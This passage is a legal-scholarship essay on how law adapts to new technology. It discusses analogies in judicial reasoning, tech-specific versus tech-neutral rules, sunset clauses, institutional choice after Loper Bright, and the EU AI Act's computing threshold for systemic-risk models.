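Much of Whitney's point still holds under this defense. Lakier prefers the cable comparison because of the role search engines play in public debate, so her choice already depends on a view of what free speech protects. Analogies also did little to limit the *Baidu* court's discretion. The court discussed an article that proposed the cable comparison and chose the newspaper comparison anyway.

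Lakier is more convincing about what happens after a court has chosen an analogy, because later judges then have a concrete case to follow or distinguish. But that precedent also makes a poor choice harder to undo. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court relied partly on an old newspaper case when it described curating a social media feed as expressive activity. Whitney had hoped courts would reconsider the comparison to newspapers, but it is now more firmly established, at least for social media.

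### When to stop stretching

Crootof and Ard would consider new law when the available analogies are inadequate, or when the rules that come with them raise further doubts about whether the law is serving its purpose. These criteria give lawmakers something to look for but set no threshold. Every analogy is incomplete, and people who benefit from one will say it is complete enough.

Their examples suggest two more practical warning signs. Lawmakers should be suspicious of an analogy if it produces a rule that nobody can obey while using the technology, or if it leaves nobody responsible for a serious harm. Even these signs require judgment, because a rule's supporters may want it to make the technology unusable, as the submarine treaties show.

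Madison raised a related doubt in the Jotwell review. He thought Crootof and Ard were right to put analogies at the center of their method, but said the method's success depends on how legal reasoning works in practice, an empirical question they do not investigate. Nobody has shown that judges who name the traits they rely on choose better analogies, though naming them makes the choices easier to criticize.

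A judge who finds every comparison inadequate still has to decide who wins. When the Montana court refused to call an automobile a wagon, the owner kept the car until Congress changed the law.

### When a chatbot gives bad medical advice

Crootof raises a current version of this problem in the University of Richmond interview, asking whether a company is liable in tort for its chatbot's faulty medical advice. Crootof does not answer this there, but the test for analogies helps distinguish the possible answers.

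A chatbot that discusses someone's symptoms resembles a doctor, but malpractice law usually requires a doctor-patient relationship. It also resembles a medical book, and US courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for mistaken information. Two readers of a mushroom guide sued its publisher after they ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 1991, saying that product liability law covers physical things and not the ideas in a book. But it said that aeronautical charts were different, since other courts had treated them as products because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass.

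Someone who asks a chatbot what dose to take may be using it more like a chart than a book. The answer addresses that person's situation, and the company can change how the system responds after release. Those traits matter if the law's purpose is to make companies prevent foreseeable injuries, but they matter less if its main aim is to keep the fear of lawsuits from restricting the flow of information.

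In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old user. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. Bad medical advice is hard to classify this way, because a lawyer could describe the same wrong dose as a false statement or as the result of a missing safeguard.

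Crootof also asks whether a company is an accessory to a crime if its chatbot's advice helps someone carry out a mass shooting. Accomplice liability generally requires intent to help, so what people at the company knew and wanted would matter more than how closely the advice fitted the user.

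## How specific new rules should be, and who should decide

When no analogy gives an acceptable answer, somebody has to write a new rule and decide how closely to tie it to the technology at issue. Crootof and Ard show the range of options with four rules for a park:

1. No AK-47s.
2. No guns.
3. No weapons.
4. No activities that might hurt others.

The first rule covers one model of rifle, so a visitor could bring a different model. The last covers anything from archery to a careless game of frisbee, and nobody can be sure beforehand what it forbids. In Crootof and Ard's terms, a tech-specific rule targets a particular technology, its users or its uses, while a tech-neutral rule applies no matter which technology someone uses. The terms are relative, so a ban on guns is tech-specific compared with a ban on weapons but tech-neutral compared with a ban on AK-47s.

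The October 2025 draft of *Technology Law* defines the terms more narrowly, in passing, saying that specific rules regulate artifacts and neutral ones regulate actors or activities. The older definition is more useful. In 2021, Crootof and Ard gave California's 2013 rules for "transportation network companies", a category made for Uber and Lyft, as an example of specific law. The draft would apparently count those rules as neutral because they regulate actors.

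A rule that is specific to one technology isn't necessarily precise. The town of Ossining, New York, asks people with leaf blowers to "exercise courtesy" and take reasonable steps to limit the disturbance, but leaves them to guess what courtesy requires. A ban on noise above 50 decibels between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. is precise, even though it covers leaf blowers, trumpets and machines that nobody has invented yet.

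### What "future-proof" rules leave out

Lawmakers often prefer neutral rules because they want to "future-proof" the law against new technology. US copyright law, for example, covers copying "by any method now known or later developed". Crootof and Ard think lawmakers rarely examine this preference, or the related one for laws that are hard to amend. Such laws may formally last longer, but they are hard to update, and their drafters may have had to weaken them to get them passed.

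Neutral rules leave more room for invention. Rwanda's drone regulations set a safety target, such as how quickly a drone must be able to stop, and let companies work out how to meet it. Broad wording also helps people agree. Governments that disagree about autonomous weapons may all accept that weapons need "meaningful human control", because each understands the phrase differently. That postpones the disagreement until someone has to apply the phrase.

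A neutral rule can also be too vague to guide anyone, or it can restrict harmless conduct. It may even keep legislators from passing a better rule, because they believe the law already covers the problem and don't want to reopen an old compromise.

Broad wording can hide assumptions about technology, too. Property law traditionally gave landowners the air above their land "up to the heavens". The rule mentioned no technology, but it assumed that nobody could make practical use of the sky. After airplanes arrived, a Minnesota court dismissed it in 1923 as the product of "an age of primitive industrial development". Laws that make truckers stop to rest assume that every truck has a human driver. Kaminski (2023) explains in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene* that this kind of failure occurs because people debate a policy with a certain setting in mind, and the way society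 uses a technology can change that setting.

The airspace rule was fairly easy to fix because judges had made it and could change it. A court has less freedom with a statute on rest stops.

### When specific rules expire

People can tell more easily what a specific rule requires, which matters most when breaking it could send them to prison. Lawmakers can also fit a specific rule to a particular problem. For example, motorcycles, cars and tractors raise different safety and emissions problems, so separate rules may work better than one rule for all motor vehicles.

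Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, has argued that even the short life of specific rules can be an advantage. A law about telephones doesn't govern the internet, so it matters less once people move online, and lawmakers have to reconsider the rules. Crootof and Ard think this is better than a fixed expiry date, which may be unrelated to how the technology changes. This kind of expiry is most useful for early rules, when lawmakers know little and are likely to make mistakes.

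Ohm was writing about surveillance, where the record is mixed. The US wiretapping law of 1968 protected communications that someone could overhear, which left out email. Congress revisited the law, but not until 1986.

Ohm's argument also depends on a new technology replacing the old one. As of 2019, New York law still required public passenger elevators to have a seat for the operator. Elevators stopped needing operators long ago, but people still call them elevators, so the rule did not lapse.

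Specific rules leave gaps that companies can design products to exploit, though Aereo tried the same thing with a broad statute by using thousands of tiny antennas. Industries can also lobby for narrow rules that suit them, which may pass with little public attention. Giving the job to a specialist agency doesn't always prevent this. After intensive lobbying, California's Public Utilities Commission wrote ride-sharing rules that imposed fewer obligations than taxi law did, and other governments soon copied them.

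In *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, Biber, Light and colleagues suggest that regulators should by default stay neutral between established firms and new ones. On that view, arranging rides through an app would not by itself justify lighter rules for Uber. Regulators could still drop a taxi rule if the app already served the rule's purpose, for example by recording who the driver was.

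### Rules that lawmakers can adjust

Lawmakers can make either kind of rule easier to correct. They often write a law's aim into a statute and let an agency fill in the details and update them. They can also add a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless they renew it. Supporters must then win a vote to keep the law, when normally opponents would have to win one to repeal it. Congress put such a clause on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress narrowed the power in 2015 and let it lapse in 2020.

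US copyright law combines a broad rule with a regular procedure for exceptions. A 1998 statute forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for some purposes that copyright law otherwise allows. Every three years, people can ask for exemptions, and the Librarian of Congress decides on the advice of the Copyright Office. Crootof and Ard report that by 2021 this process had led to exemptions for fourteen classes of works.

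They add that many scholars find the process inadequate. An exemption may let a farmer break the lock on a tractor's software to repair the tractor, but it doesn't let anyone sell the farmer a tool for doing so. In 2012 the Librarian refused to renew an exemption for unlocking newly bought phones so that they would work on another network, and Congress had to restore it in 2014. The procedure makes the rule adjustable, but people who want to do something harmless have to seek the exemption themselves.

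Treaties vary in the same way. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. This protects defendants, but new kinds of wrongdoing may go unpunished. A 1980 convention on conventional weapons is a framework to which states can add protocols. It now has five, including one on blinding lasers.

### Courts, legislatures and agencies

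A legislature settles most questions itself when it bans something specific from a park, such as AK-47s. If it bans dangerous activities instead, police, prosecutors and judges choose the analogies that determine what the ban covers. They can see how people use a technology, but they may also apply a rule in ways far from its purpose. Airbnb, for instance, invoked Section 230, which courts understand as a protection for online speech, against restrictions on short-term rentals.

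Crootof and Ard therefore want lawmakers to consider which institution could best handle the doubts that a rule will leave behind.

Courts have to decide the cases people bring, even when the law is unclear, while a legislature can choose not to act. But judges depend heavily on what the parties tell them, usually act only after a dispute has arisen, and can't set up a licensing scheme. A legislature has much wider authority and answers to voters, though it is often slow and rarely has expertise. An agency can hire engineers and watch an industry continuously, but it has only the powers a statute gives it, and decades of added procedure have slowed its rulemaking.

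Ard's *Making Sense of Legal Disruption* (2022) uses this comparison to explain what it means for technology to disrupt law. Ard argues that disruption occurs when a technology raises questions that existing institutions lack the authority, competence or legitimacy to resolve in the usual ways. Social upheaval alone doesn't count, because it reveals little about how law responds. Nor does a change in legal doctrine, which is normal in a working legal system. On this account, whether a question is disruptive depends more on whether an institution can resolve it than on how hard it is.

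Having too many institutions involved can also cause trouble. A John Deere tractor, which now runs on software, arguably falls under ten federal agencies, from the Department of Agriculture to the National Security Agency.

Railroads are an early example of a mismatch between a problem and the institution asked to solve it. In the 1880s the public and the railroads themselves pressed Congress to deal with unfair business practices. Congress wanted to regulate shipping rates but lacked the economic expertise to set them and the means to monitor the industry. In 1882 House members disagreed about whether to create a commission or let people sue over discriminatory rates. Supporters of a commission doubted that ordinary courts, hearing one case at a time, would be expert or quick enough. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, and Crootof and Ard call it the first independent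 administrative agency.

Ard and Crootof present the Interstate Commerce Commission as a solution, but for its first two decades it lacked the authority to make full use of the expertise it was designed to have. The 1887 statute required rates to be "reasonable and just", but the Supreme Court held in 1897 that the commission had no power to set them. Congress granted that power in 1906.

Power can also move to an existing institution. When courts and legislatures failed to deal adequately with how internet companies handled personal data, the Federal Trade Commission stepped in, using an old, broad statute against unfair or deceptive practices. The agency's settlements became a kind of privacy case law, because lawyers study them to learn what it will object to. This arrangement pairs a neutral rule with a specialist interpreter. But companies usually settle, so judges have had few chances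 to test the agency's reading of the statute.

Crootof and Ard treat both cases as examples of reassessing a whole legal regime, the most drastic response in their method. A technology can make this necessary by removing something the regime depends on. Controls on gun sales, for example, depend on people buying guns, but people can now print them at home.

### After *Loper Bright*

When Crootof and Ard published their article in 2021, US courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, but they must decide for themselves what the statute means.

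This changes the effect of a neutral rule, because broad wording in a regulatory statute used to leave much of the later decision-making to an expert agency and now leaves more to judges. In 2005, for example, the Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission decide how to classify cable internet service, and the agency later reclassified broadband several times as administrations changed. In January 2025 a federal appeals court, relying on *Loper Bright*, decided the classification itself and struck down rules that barred internet providers from favoring some traffic over other traffic. The law may now be more stable, but the court based its answer on definitions that Congress wrote in 1996, and the agency can no longer revise that answer as the industry changes.

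Congress can still give an agency discretion, such as by telling it to define a term or set a limit. Courts then check that the agency stays within its authority and reasons properly. A legislature that wants experts to keep a rule current should therefore say so expressly rather than rely on vague wording.

In *Judicial Accountability*, Bernstein (2025) examines the argument that moving power from agencies to courts is justified because courts are more accountable. Bernstein understands accountability as making reasoned decisions and justifying them to people who can evaluate, influence or override them. Agencies do fairly well by this measure, since they usually have to publish a proposed regulation, answer significant public comments and then defend the result in court. Judges also publish reasons, but the public has much less opportunity to influence a ruling beforehand.

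### The case for leaving technology to general law

Some scholars would rely on courts even more. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues for a permissive approach in which judges adapt the general law of torts, contracts and property case by case.

One reason is that existing law already covers many supposedly new abuses. Shopping websites use fake countdown timers to hurry customers, for example, but fraud law and consumer protection statutes already forbid such deception. Another reason is that lawmakers can't know enough to write ideal rules. Dickinson draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals and emerges only as they make choices. For autonomous cars, a legislature would need to know how people in each place weigh safety against convenience.

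Specific statutes can also favor large firms. When Mississippi required social media companies to verify users' ages, the smaller network Bluesky withdrew from the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. And statutes can outlast the conditions they were written for. Congress passed a law against computer hacking in the 1980s, and federal courts later disagreed for years about how much ordinary computer use it covered. The Supreme Court adopted a narrower reading in 2021 by a vote of six to three.

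Crootof and Ard accept much of this. They also think most existing law fits most new technologies, and they share the worry about lobbying. They cite Ohm's point that a bad statute does more damage than a bad judicial precedent, because it applies more widely and is harder to revise. This is a good reason to leave a question to the courts while lawmakers know little about it.

But general law often needs help from a legislature. Common-law fraud requires proof that the seller meant to deceive, and consumer protection statutes removed this requirement. Dickinson accepts such statutes when they are broad, so the disagreement is mainly about narrow ones. Broad standards also have drawbacks. From 1995 to 1998, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and told drivers to go at a reasonable speed. The state supreme court struck the law down as too vague, and the legislature restored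 a numerical limit.

Courts also have to wait for someone to sue. *A Window of Opportunity to Regulate Addictive Technologies* (2022) argues that users did not notice the designs that kept them on their screens. By the time public reports drew attention to the problem, the companies' business models and their users' habits were already entrenched. Judges could do little about a harm that nobody had recognized. Regulators didn't act either, partly because they preferred to wait and see.

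Judge-made law has not always been politically neutral either. Crootof and Ard describe how nineteenth-century American courts weakened landowners' rights so that industrialists could lay railroads, pollute, and flood land for mills. Historians disagree about how much judges intended to help industry, but this history makes it hard to treat general law as a neutral starting point that only legislatures disturb.

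Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, thinks the goal should be a legal system that keeps treating different technologies fairly and effectively as they change, rather than neutral wording. Britain's response to cloning shows how Parliament and the courts can quickly repair the damage when a statute's wording fails. A 1990 statute defined an embryo by reference to fertilization, which cloning doesn't involve. In November 2001 a court held that the statute did not cover cloned embryos, and within weeks Parliament banned placing one in a woman. Higher courts then read the 1990 statute to cover cloned embryos, which let the existing licensing agency oversee research on them.

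Crootof and Ard largely agree with Bennett Moses. They cite her earlier argument that no language can be completely neutral, and they want lawmakers to choose wording with the later interpreter in mind. But their 2021 article doesn't fully explain how to choose that wording, which it leaves for later work. Ard's criteria of authority, competence and legitimacy help identify an institution's weaknesses, but they don't determine what to do when the most expert body is also the least legitimate.

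### The EU's computing threshold for AI models

The European Union's AI Act is a useful test of these ideas, though this application is not Ard and Crootof's. The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", such as testing the models and reporting serious incidents. The main criterion, whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", is broad. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). That threshold is specific and exact, so a company can estimate in advance whether its model will cross it.

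The threshold can become both underinclusive and overinclusive. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more models will cross it, including some that may be unremarkable by then. The count also leaves out the computing a model does when it answers questions, which developers can increase to get better results. Ohm's sunset won't solve this, because developers will still train models, just as buildings still have elevators.

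So the Act depends on someone adjusting the threshold. The European Commission can do this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents national governments) objects within a set period. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, for example after a warning from a panel of independent experts. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose one.

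This gives the power to a body that can get expert advice and act faster than a legislature, while elected politicians keep a veto. But people whom a model just below the threshold might harm will probably find it harder to organize than companies just above it, so they need the expert panel most. Regular reviews of the threshold would also help, because they would happen without anyone having to organize to ask for them.
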